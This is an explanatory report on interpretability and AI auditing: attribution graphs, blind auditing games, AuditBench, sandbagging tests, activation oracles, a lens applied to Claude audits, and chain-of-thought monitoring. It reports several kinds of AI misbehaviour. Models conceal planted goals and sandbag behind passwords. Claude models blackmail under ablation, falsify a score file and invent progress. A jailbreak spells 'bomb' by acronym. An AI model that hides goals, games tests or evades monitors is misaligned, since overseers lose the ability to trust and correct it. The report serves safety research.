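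Even a short prompt can produce millions of such connections, so a program prunes the graph. To measure each node's influence on the output, it converts every feature's inputs into shares that add up to 1, multiplies the shares along each path from the node to the output, and adds up the results. In the example, Texas supplies half the input to "say Austin". If a Dallas feature supplies 80% of the input to Texas, the path from Dallas through Texas counts for 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The program then keeps the most influential nodes. Ameisen and colleagues found that they could typically remove nine out of ten nodes while losing only 20% of the behaviour explained.

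Researchers then read the passages on which each remaining feature fires, label the feature and group features that play the same role on this prompt, all by hand. One prompt contained the word "Digital", which activated three features that respond to the word in different spellings and contexts. The model was completing an acronym, so only the word's first letter mattered, and the researchers treated the three features as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

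The graph describes the corrected substitute, which could reach the right output by a different route from the original model. The researchers therefore suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first and then its capital. It might also have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin from similar sentences in its training text.

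The graph contained both routes. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, and the two branches met in features that promoted "Austin". A direct connection also ran from Dallas to Austin. The researchers then changed one group of features at a time in the original model.

| Change inside the model | What happened |
|---|---|
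| Suppress "Dallas" | Texas features weakened, "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals |
| Suppress "capital" | "Say a capital" features weakened, and Texas features hardly changed |
| Suppress "say a capital" | The model continued with something other than a capital |
| Replace "Texas" with "California" | The model answered "Sacramento" |

For the last test, the researchers ran the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. They then went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and turned on the California ones, and the model answered Sacramento. The prompt still said Dallas, so a memorised link from Dallas to Austin can't explain the new answer. The result shows the model uses the state to find the capital, but not how much of the original answer came from this step and how much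 from the memorised link.

The other tests are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers choose how strongly to change a feature and over which layers, and Ameisen and colleagues typically searched for the layers that gave the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues also note that the test's design forces some effects on features inside the altered layers to agree with the graph. They give most weight to changes in the model's output, and by that standard Sacramento is the best result in the table. They chose the labels and groups before measuring any effects, which made it harder to fit the explanation to the results.

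### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59. When asked how it got there, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, but the attribution graph for the original answer shows no such procedure.

The model worked along two paths at once. One estimated the size of the sum and activated a feature for sums near 92. The other worked out the last digit. In that path, a feature that fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths favoured 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

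The model needs the intermediate 6-and-9 feature because a feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. A single feature that detected every pair of digits summing to 5 would have to fire for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But the inputs from those two pairs have the same total as the inputs from 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, which use the same four digits, so at least one of the wrong pairs would also pass the threshold. The model therefore has to recognise particular pairs first and then combine them.

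When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a first number ending in 6, the path for the last digit failed but the estimate of size remained, and the model answered 98. They warn against reading much into the exact numbers. An answer of 98 is consistent with the model adding 9 to 9, but when they suppressed the features for a second number ending in 9, the model answered 91. Adding 6 to 6 would have given 92, which ends in 2 as 12 does.

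Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned the two skills. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people had written, but it learned to add through training that rewarded correct predictions, whatever the method. A model's honest-sounding account of a calculation can therefore be unrelated to how it did the calculation. The same problem affects the longer reasoning that models write out before they answer.

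The graph is stronger evidence that the model doesn't use the school method than that it uses the exact method shown. In a later replication report, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues cite separate research that found models represent numbers along a helix and add them by something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs of the same task break the helix into many entries like those in a lookup table. Both descriptions may capture part of what happens, but the choice of tool affects which one a researcher sees.

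### Where the graphs fail

The published examples are cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then they found only a small part of the mechanism.

Error nodes account for some of the failures. They influence later features, but nobody can interpret them or trace where they came from. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude a request for password-stealing software disguised with scrambled spelling. Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't tell what triggered the refusal. They suspect that the transcoder did badly because the text was so unlike its training data. People who investigate attacks on models will often deal with such text.

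Attribution graphs also don't explain why the model attends where it does, because the method holds attention patterns fixed. In one test, the model was given three options for the year the Second World War ended and correctly chose B. The graph traces that answer to a feature that fires on text following "(b)". It doesn't show how the model selected 1945, because that selection happened in the attention layers.

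A graph also normally includes only active features, although an inactive one can matter just as much. Claude has "can't answer" features that are on by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher has to pick out the relevant feature from tens of millions of inactive ones and find out why it was inactive. Lindsey and colleagues did this by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about a made-up person, Michael Batkin, which worked because they already suspected what to look for.

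Attribution graphs are less reliable for longer chains of influence. Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the corrected substitute and in the original model. The effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

Attribution graphs also take a lot of work to interpret. According to Lindsey and colleagues, a trained reader can see the overall picture in one or two hours when the method works, and testing it takes longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words, while current models may write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer.

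### From a company's method to a shared one

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced a free library and a public interface on 29 May 2025. Two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, wrote the library. Decode Research built the interface into its website, Neuronpedia. Anthropic also benefited from research that another company had shared. The graphs for Google's Gemma 2 model used transcoders that Google DeepMind had already released with Gemma Scope, so Anthropic didn't have to train any for that model.

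The library, *circuit-tracer*, calculates the contributions, displays the graph and lets the user set a feature to any value and see how the output changes. Someone without a powerful computer can do much of this on Neuronpedia. The first supported models were small, Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion), and the developers later added a Qwen model with 4 billion.

In the replication report, Lindsey and colleagues, a group of researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, say that other groups reproduced many of the original findings. Given a similar sentence about Dallas, Gemma 2 also activated Texas features before "say Austin" features, and it used shortcuts as well. The results were therefore much the same in a second company's model, but the replication wasn't independent because Anthropic staff took part. By the time of the report,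 people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia.

Hanna and Aaron Mueller used the method to study how the small Llama model reads a fragment such as "Because the suspect changed the file", where the file may be what the suspect changed or the subject of the next clause. They found features that mark the end of a clause, and changing these features changed how the model continued the sentence. Goodfire used the method to study how GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. The resulting graph contained features that work only for particular years, and it differed somewhat from the findings of an earlier study that examined the same behaviour with other methods. Goodfire attributes this partly to the way transcoders learn, which favours narrow features.

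EleutherAI wrote a second open library. The report's contributors also found that transcoders trained separately for each layer were worse than cross-layer ones, but not dramatically. This matters to universities because the per-layer transcoders need much less memory. Storing the activations for a billion tokens from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model takes over 130 terabytes, but the contributors found that training on small batches of fresh activations works with little loss.

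The computing cost for small models is modest. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a cross-layer transcoder for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 would take about 210 hours to train on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, and one for the 9-billion version about 3,844 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $630 and $11,500. The second would cost about 18 times as much because the model is larger and the transcoder would have two and a half times as many features and be trained on three times as much text.

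The replication report describes extending the method to larger models as unfinished work. Small models are easier to trace, but less of what they do needs explaining, and the contributors concede that the mechanisms they found were often less exciting than those in Claude. They also mention a proposed extension that traces attention, which nobody had yet reproduced on open models. The method is a public good, but using it on a closed model such as Claude is still a club good, because that requires the weights and a transcoder trained for that model. Outsiders can browse the Claude graphs that Anthropic published but can't make new ones.

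### What a graph could tell a court

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude produced a piece of medical advice, the kind that a patient might ask a court to investigate if it turned out to be bad. They described a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant, with high blood pressure, a headache and pain on the right side of the abdomen, and Claude suggested asking about vision problems. In the graph, pregnancy and blood pressure were the strongest inputs to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication that the prompt never named, and those features led to the suggested question. When the researchers suppressed them, Claude instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, a symptom of gallbladder trouble, which was the other diagnosis in the graph.

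An expert witness could explain such a result to a judge and demonstrate it on the original model if the developer had kept the exact prompt and the version of the model that answered it. The opposing side could repeat the test if it had the same access, and could also dispute the labels and the grouping, which depend on judgement. In another medical example, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model had weighed the two likely diagnoses.

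Each graph explains one token, so an expert has to decide which word of a long answer to trace. Claude starts refusals with "I apologize", so an expert can trace the first word to study the decision to refuse, but no single word serves that purpose when bad advice is spread over three paragraphs.

Finding a cause and confirming it by intervention is reasonable evidence that it played a part in that output, but finding nothing is much weaker evidence that a model has no fault. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model contains a certain fault, and that tracing would reveal the fault a quarter of the time if it were there and never raise a false alarm. If tracing finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 16%. Lindsey and colleagues also conclude, without giving numbers, that a failed search should change anyone's view of a dangerous model only very modestly,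 so a company that presents graphs that show no fault as proof of safety is claiming more than the method's inventors do.

A court can settle some questions without a graph. If the complaint is that a chatbot gives worse advice to people who write in a certain dialect, an investigator can send it the same question a few hundred times in that dialect and in another, then compare the answers. This requires only black-box access and shows how often the harm occurs. A graph would then help the investigator find out what in the model links the dialect to the advice and whether the developer's proposed repair removes the link.

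A graph of one answer also isn't enough to establish how the model behaves in general. Lindsey and colleagues call attribution graphs "execution traces." A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers. Even similar prompts can produce different graphs. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the three pruned graphs shared only 10 of the 27 multilingual features the researchers had grouped together, although 20 of the 27 were active in all three languages.

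A model's behaviour can change just as easily. One trick got Claude to start giving bomb-making instructions by having it spell "bomb" from the initials of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block". After Claude had written "To make a bomb," it had only about a 5% chance of switching to a refusal. When the researchers replaced "Mustard" with "Metabolism", it was very likely to refuse at that point. A regulator who used an accurate graph of one conversation to predict Claude's behaviour in the other would have been misled.

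To support a general claim, researchers have to test the mechanism they found on new prompts. Lindsey and colleagues did this with rhyme. In one couplet, features for the word "rabbit" were active before Claude began the line that ended with it, which suggested that the model plans its rhymes. The researchers then forced "rabbit" or "green" into the planning position in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the forced word 70% of the time. Without forcing any words, they found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. They couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned in the rest or the transcoder had missed the planning.

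## Looking for hidden goals: blind audits and system cards

An attribution graph explains an answer that somebody has already chosen. An auditor looking for a hidden goal doesn't know which answers to examine, and the model may have learned to deny the goal when asked. It is also hard to tell how well auditors do, because nobody knows what an ordinary model hides. Researchers therefore test them with an auditing game, in which they train a model to have a hidden goal and ask people who don't know the goal to find it.

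In March 2025, Sam Marks and colleagues published the results of a blind auditing game in which three of four teams found the model's hidden goal. Auditors did worse in later games, which used more models and better concealment.

### A model that pleased its graders

Companies often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores the chatbot's answers in place of a human judge. If the reward model has a bias, the chatbot can get higher scores by catering to the bias than by helping the user. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) re-examines the model from the game and describes how it exploited such biases. Marks and colleagues had trained it to believe that reward models have a fixed set of biases, such as preferring answers that recommend bottled water and recipes that contain chocolate, to cater to those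 biases, and to conceal that it was doing so. A user who asked for a banana bread recipe might get one with chocolate in it without knowing why.

The teams didn't know about any of this when they began. The game tested auditors with black-box and with white-box access. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports the result of three teams out of four and describes a trick that came from the game. A chat model normally writes the assistant's side of a conversation, but an auditor can have it write the user's next message. The model has learned not to reveal its secret when it answers as the assistant, but it may reveal it when it writes as the user. The trick requires more control over the prompt than an ordinary chat window allows, but it doesn't require access to the weights.

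The game showed that people can find a concealed goal without being told what it is. Four teams are too few to show how much access to the weights or the training data helps, since one team may be more skilled or luckier than another. The training data could also make the goal particularly easy to find in a game like this. If the organisers planted the goal with written documents, an auditor can search for them, but a goal that arose by accident may have no such source.

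The set-up was also artificial because the teams investigated only one model, which had a hidden goal, so the game couldn't measure how often they would report a hidden goal in a model that had none. The same people couldn't play again once they knew the answer. Bricken and colleagues dealt with the second problem by replacing the human teams with AI agents, which can start each audit with no memory of the last, but they used the same model.

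### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues, who worked mainly at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme, built a larger test. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours include flattering every user, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training a model on conversations that showed it or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then revealed the behaviour when asked about it, so the researchers trained them to conceal it. One method used only answers that didn't reveal the behaviour as examples. A stronger one also used the models' own revealing answers as examples of what to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of teaching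 concealment produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most trials, use one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses, and it succeeded if another language model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
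|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and messages written as the user, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced openings to the model's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the model's internals. In text completion, for example, the auditing agent drops the chat format and has the model continue ordinary text. The helper model writes many different prompts and tries them all. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone, partly because the agent neglected them. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never tried it.

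White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker concealment training, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training. Steering towards honesty did the most damage, because it often made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on them.

Results varied widely between behaviours, which the averages don't show. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turned to specific laws. The agent found this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 15 with text completion using the helper. The autoencoder helped because it showed features related to AI governance, which the agent followed up. No white-box tool helped with the model that favoured Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had that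 model write as the user, the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how it treated people from different companies.

Good evidence didn't always lead the agent to the hidden behavior. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable agent or a human expert might have learned more from the same evidence, so the benchmark measures the auditor as well as the tool.

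The agent did worst on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger concealment training. Its average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Real hidden goals could be even harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that narrow training of this kind changes a small and readable part of a model, while a goal that emerges during ordinary training may be more spread out. Their main results also come from a single base model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters.

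Like the first game, AuditBench can't measure how often an auditor would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. Every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, and the agent always has to give ten guesses.

Human players can't repeat a game once they know the answer, but AuditBench is close to a true public good. Sheshadri and colleagues released the models, the training data and the agent, as well as versions of the models based on the smaller Qwen 3. Anyone with enough computing power can use them to test a new tool. The benchmark may gradually become less useful if future agents learn the 14 behaviours from the published paper.

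### False alarms in a government test

Developers and governments rely on tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which safeguards a model needs. These tests would be misleading if a model hid what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested whether auditors could detect it. Most of these researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

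A red team prepared five models. Two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. With the password they did well, which proved that they had the ability. The other three did not underperform in this way, but the red team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious. A blue team had to work out which models were underperforming. It had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes for deception, and then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

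In the first phase, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three innocent models and missed one of the two sandbaggers. Only one of the four models it accused was guilty (25%), compared with two of all five (40%), so an accused model was slightly more likely to be innocent than one picked at random. In the second phase, the team classified two of the five correctly, the same score it would have got by accusing every model.

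The red team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model, so their wrong answers looked like genuine mistakes. The probes did better than the black-box methods, and correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger across many tests. But unusual behavior in the benign models also triggered the probes, and the blue team couldn't tell which signals to trust. White-box access was more useful here than in AuditBench, but it still wasn't enough for the blue team to win.

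The most effective method was to train each model on correct answers to the test in question, without reading its activations. A single example was enough to bring every sandbagging model up to full performance. The training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been.

A government may not need that proof. To find out how much a model could help someone build a weapon, it can have the model trained on a few correct answers and then measure what it can do. Taylor and colleagues recommend this to developers as a short-term measure. It works only if someone can write correct answers to the test, and an outside auditor would need permission to train the model, which black-box access does not include. They also warn that a model locked with a password may be easier to restore than one that sandbags because of its own goals. They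 could not estimate reliable error rates because they had only ten models, including those from an easier practice round, and one blue team.

### Asking a model about another model's activations

An activation oracle answers questions about a model's activations in ordinary language, whereas a probe gives a score for one property and a dictionary gives a list of features that somebody has to interpret. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes making one by training a copy of a language model to read activations from the original or from a further-trained version of it.

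To use it, a researcher runs the suspect model on a prompt and copies some of its activations. The researcher then gives the oracle a question, such as what the secret word is, with placeholder tokens in front of it. At each placeholder, a program adds a copied activation v to the oracle's own activation h:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖,

where ‖h‖ is the length of h. If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. A copied activation of (20, 0) shrinks to (5, 0), and the result is (8, 4). Only the direction of the copied activation matters, so a very large one can't drown out everything else.

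The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In some, it answers questions about a model's hidden instructions or about a property of a text, such as whether a review is positive. In others, it predicts the words that came before or after the activations. For a model with 8 billion parameters, this training took 10 hours on one H100 chip. Renting the chip for that long would cost about $30.

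Karvonen and colleagues tried their oracle on 20 models that give hints about a secret word but have learned never to say it. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On four auditing tasks, oracles matched or beat every earlier white-box method, and on three of them they matched or beat every other method of any kind. But most of the oracle's answers on the secret-word test were wrong, and because its training doesn't teach it to express uncertainty, its wrong answers often sound as confident as its right ones.

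An oracle can also be right because it reconstructs the text that the suspect model has read, using traces in the activations, and then answers from that text as any reader could. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to discourage this by training on questions about what a model would go on to write in its reasoning, chosen so that the text so far wouldn't give away the answer. This and some smaller changes raised the score on their own benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where guessing would score 0.

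Their oracles still hallucinate often, but an auditor can reduce the problem by asking the same question several times. In their version of the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues accepted an answer only if at least 8 of 10 attempts agreed, 94.3% of accepted answers were right, but only 19.4% of cases produced one. An auditor who works this way can put some trust in an accepted answer but learns little when there isn't one.

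Bauer and colleagues also found that in many settings a person could learn the same thing by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They expect oracles to be most useful for models that do much of their reasoning without writing it down.

### The words a model might say

The method that Gurnee and colleagues developed at Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, gives a list of words instead of an answer to a question. For each layer, they measure how a small change in the activations there would change the activations in the last layer, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this over 1,000 texts:

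J = average of ∂h_last / ∂h_layer.

To read an activation, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's usual final step, which turns activations into scores for words. The result is a ranked list of the words that this activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later. An activation might promote a word for reasons peculiar to one text, and the averaging is meant to remove such effects.

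Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers prompted Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens's list of words included "spider", although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the one for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8, which shows that the model was using what the lens had picked up.

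The lens covers only part of what a model does. In its basic form, it finds only concepts that a single token can express. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) write in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the patterns it finds account for less than 10% of the variation in any layer's activations. Gurnee and colleagues found that routine tasks can bypass these patterns and acknowledge that a well-practised misbehaviour might too.

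They also tried the lens on the model from the first auditing game. The words "reward" and "bias" regularly appeared among the top 25 at the start of its answers, even when it was asked to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared for a version of the model without the hidden goal. The result is impressive, but the test wasn't blind, because the researchers chose to count those two words knowing what the goal was. Most of the other words on the lists were ordinary, such as "chat" and "assistant", and an auditor who didn't know the goal might have overlooked the two that mattered. Comparing the model with a version without the goal would make them stand out, but usually only the developer has an earlier version to compare.

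In another test, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had become more broadly misaligned as a result. As the model began to answer ordinary programming requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly". It showed nothing unusual on other subjects, so an auditor who asked only about history or cooking would have found no sign of a problem.

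### Internal evidence about Claude

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, a report on the model's tests and risks. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to six cases from Anthropic's audits of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

The Sonnet 4.5 case is the most important because it changed what a test result meant. In the scenario, the model works as an email assistant and learns that an executive who is having an affair plans to shut it down. Sonnet 4.5 didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials, but in 71% of trials it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. The lens also showed the words "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt. When the researchers removed the directions for about 30 such words from the model's activations, it mentioned a test in only 3% of trials and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

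The model still refused in 167 trials, often on ethical grounds, so its good behaviour didn't depend entirely on suspecting a test. Removing the directions may also have disturbed the model in other ways, and a 7% rate in a staged scenario is weak evidence about ordinary use. Even so, the original score of zero had made the model look safer than it was. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. After a meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) drew up research priorities, including tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

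The Opus 4.5 system card discusses a case in which the auditor gave the model fabricated search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and deployed unsafe models. The model ignored the results and reported invented progress in interpretability instead. Judging by the answer alone, the model might have been covering up bad news about its maker. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, which suggests that it took them for an attempt to manipulate it. That is a more reassuring explanation for ignoring them, but it doesn't excuse the invented progress.

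The Opus 4.6 cases come from its pre-release audit. In one, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the file containing the score instead. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false values. Gurnee and colleagues think "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible. The words add some evidence about intent, but the transcript already showed that the model had falsified the score. "Manipulation" can also mislead, since it is an ordinary term for processing data.

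Gurnee and colleagues don't connect any of these readings with a decision to delay or restrict a release. The clearest change was in how to interpret the blackmail test, and they published that in July 2026, after Anthropic had released newer models. To affect a release, such an experiment has to be part of the pre-release audit, and the company has to say in advance what result would make it wait.

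Outsiders can't repeat these experiments on Claude, for the same reason they can't make new attribution graphs for it. They also can't tell how many other cases the company looked at before it chose these six. But they can test the method on open-weight models, because Anthropic released the code and a demo for them. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, independently replicated some of the findings on one of those models.

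### Can interpretability find deception reliably?

In April 2025, a month after the first auditing game, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that interpretability is urgent because people need to understand AI models before the models become much more powerful. Nanda argued the same year that interpretability won't reliably find deception. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further and criticised attempts to explain large models through their inner workings.

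The blackmail test supports Amodei's case that the work is needed. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, more tests of the same kind won't show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The researchers could measure the effect of that suspicion because they could remove it from the model's activations. But needing a reliable method soon doesn't make it likely that we'll have one, and the audits so far suggest that Nanda is right about existing methods.

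Suppose an audit of a real model missed hidden behaviours as often as the agent did on the hardest AuditBench models, and never flagged a model that had none. A clean report would then reduce the odds that the model has a hidden behaviour by only 22%. If the real model were like the easiest ones and the auditor had the best tool, the reduction would be 87%. An auditor doesn't know which of these a real model resembles, and Sheshadri and colleagues recommend staying uncertain about it. A clean audit therefore doesn't certify that a model is safe, and neither does an attribution graph that shows no fault.

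Finding something is better evidence than finding nothing, if somebody can check it. The AuditBench agent that saw features about AI governance then asked the model about particular laws, and the model's answers confirmed the bias. In the sandbagging game, the blue team accused innocent models largely because they looked suspicious, and most of its accusations were wrong. A suspicious word or a high probe score is a reason to investigate further, and the case against a model should rest on what that investigation finds.

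The results also partly support Hendrycks and Hiscott's criticism. Dictionaries helped little in AuditBench, and the best tools there needed no access to the model's internals. Activation oracles did better than dictionaries, but they don't explain how a model works. Karvonen and colleagues accept that an oracle shows no mechanism behind its answer, so researchers can't check the answer by following the steps that led to it.

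Still, someone who doubts that a large model can ever be fully explained can have good reasons to look inside it. Probes gave the blue team its best evidence before it was allowed to train the models, and the blackmail experiment depended on changing activations. Nanda's own work fits this view. He co-authored *Building Better Activation Oracles*, which concludes that oracles are useful for some questions and that their current failures are no reason to abandon the approach.

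Auditors most need better information about their own error rates. AuditBench has 56 models with planted behaviours and none without, while Taylor and colleagues had six models with nothing planted across their two games. A public agency could pay for a larger collection containing both kinds, and keep some of the models secret so that neither auditors nor their tools can learn the answers. A company that reports that an internal audit found no problems could then run the same audit on those models and publish how many planted goals it missed and how many models it wrongly flagged.

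## Keeping a model's written reasoning readable

A chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. It can run to many pages, and reading it doesn't require access to the model's weights or activations. Developers often have a second model, called a monitor, read it and flag signs of trouble. Investigators can also review it after something goes wrong.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps only as long as the text reflects what the model is doing, and some training methods weaken that link. In July 2025, researchers from several competing AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute asked developers to protect the link. Fourteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

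### Why hard problems end up in the text

The joint paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), starts from a limit of the transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models. As a transformer produces a token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. A result from a late layer can reach an early one only if the model writes it as a token, which then becomes part of its input.

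Suppose a model has 60 layers and each step of a calculation takes at least one layer. If the calculation has 200 steps and each needs the result of the one before, the model can't do them all in a single pass. If it writes k tokens before answering, it can do at most 60 × (k + 1) steps, so it has to write at least three tokens. In practice it would need many more, because one token holds very little information.

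Korbak and colleagues think the most severe harms, such as a model sabotaging its developer's work or copying its own weights out of the company, will mostly require long planning. Some of that planning would then have to appear in the model's written reasoning. People can usually understand this text because models learn from human writing and tend to use words as people do. But the text might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and some dangerous acts may need hardly any reasoning.

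Models also write out reasoning when they don't need to. In tests, they have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage" before doing so. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. A monitor can catch a lot of misbehaviour this way, but a model could stop thinking out loud without losing any ability. A harmless-looking chain of thought is therefore weak evidence that a model behaved well on a task it could do without writing anything.

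OpenAI tried such a monitor in early 2025 while training what was then its most advanced model. *CoT Monitoring* describes how GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, checked that model's work on programming tasks for cheating. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the other model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs. This matters because overseers will often have to use a less capable model to check a more capable one.

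A monitor can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose a company's agents (models that carry out tasks using software tools) take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones. The monitor is close to useless if a person has to investigate every alarm, but false alarms do little harm if the company can have the agent try the flagged step again, as Korbak and colleagues suggest.

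### Faithfulness and monitorability

A chain of thought is faithful if it states the real reasons for what the model does, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect or predict what the model is doing. Monitorability matters more to an overseer. Suppose a model has to repair a program, notices that it can pass the tests without fixing the program, and writes code that does so while describing this as an elegant repair. Its stated reason is false, but a reader can still see that it is cheating.

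Researchers often test faithfulness with hints. They ask a model a question, ask it again with a hint that points to a particular answer, and look at the cases where the model switches to that answer. The hint probably caused the switch, so a faithful chain of thought would mention the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic concluded from experiments in 2025 that reasoning models' chains of thought are not always faithful (*Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, cited by Korbak and colleagues).

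Korbak and colleagues accept that chains of thought are incomplete, but they don't think such tests settle how useful monitoring is. The tests mostly use simple questions, and a model can follow a hint without extended reasoning. They measure how likely a model is to mention something and provide little evidence about tasks that force the model to write out its reasoning. A later benchmark, MonitorBench, supports this distinction. According to *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), monitors did worse when a planted cue mainly affected the final answer than when a further condition shaped the reasoning leading to it.

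Some kinds of influence are hard to detect even in long chains of thought. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tested seven reasoning models in four settings, including one where the model chose between two options after a nudge towards one of them. The researchers counted how often a monitor detected the nudge's influence when it had changed the choice. They set the models to reason at length, partly because an OpenAI evaluation by Guan and colleagues (2025) had found that longer chains of thought tend to be more monitorable. But longer reasoning takes more time and computing, so a developer that wants fast, cheap answers has a reason to shorten it.

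In the same study, the monitor could read only a summary of the Claude 4.5 models' reasoning, because Anthropic doesn't give customers the full text. The full chain of thought is a club good, available to Anthropic's staff, and any monitor a customer builds has to rely on the summary Anthropic provides.

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* cites work by Algaba and colleagues in which a model's reasoning helped a reader predict whether its answer was correct. How much it helped depended on the reader's ability and on how much of the prompt the reader could see. A monitorability score therefore depends on the monitor as well as the model.

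*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers a check that needs fewer resources. A language model rates the chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The rating prompt is public and any capable model can apply it, so this part of the work is a public good, though it is of little use to anyone who can't get the full chains of thought.

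### What the joint paper asked for

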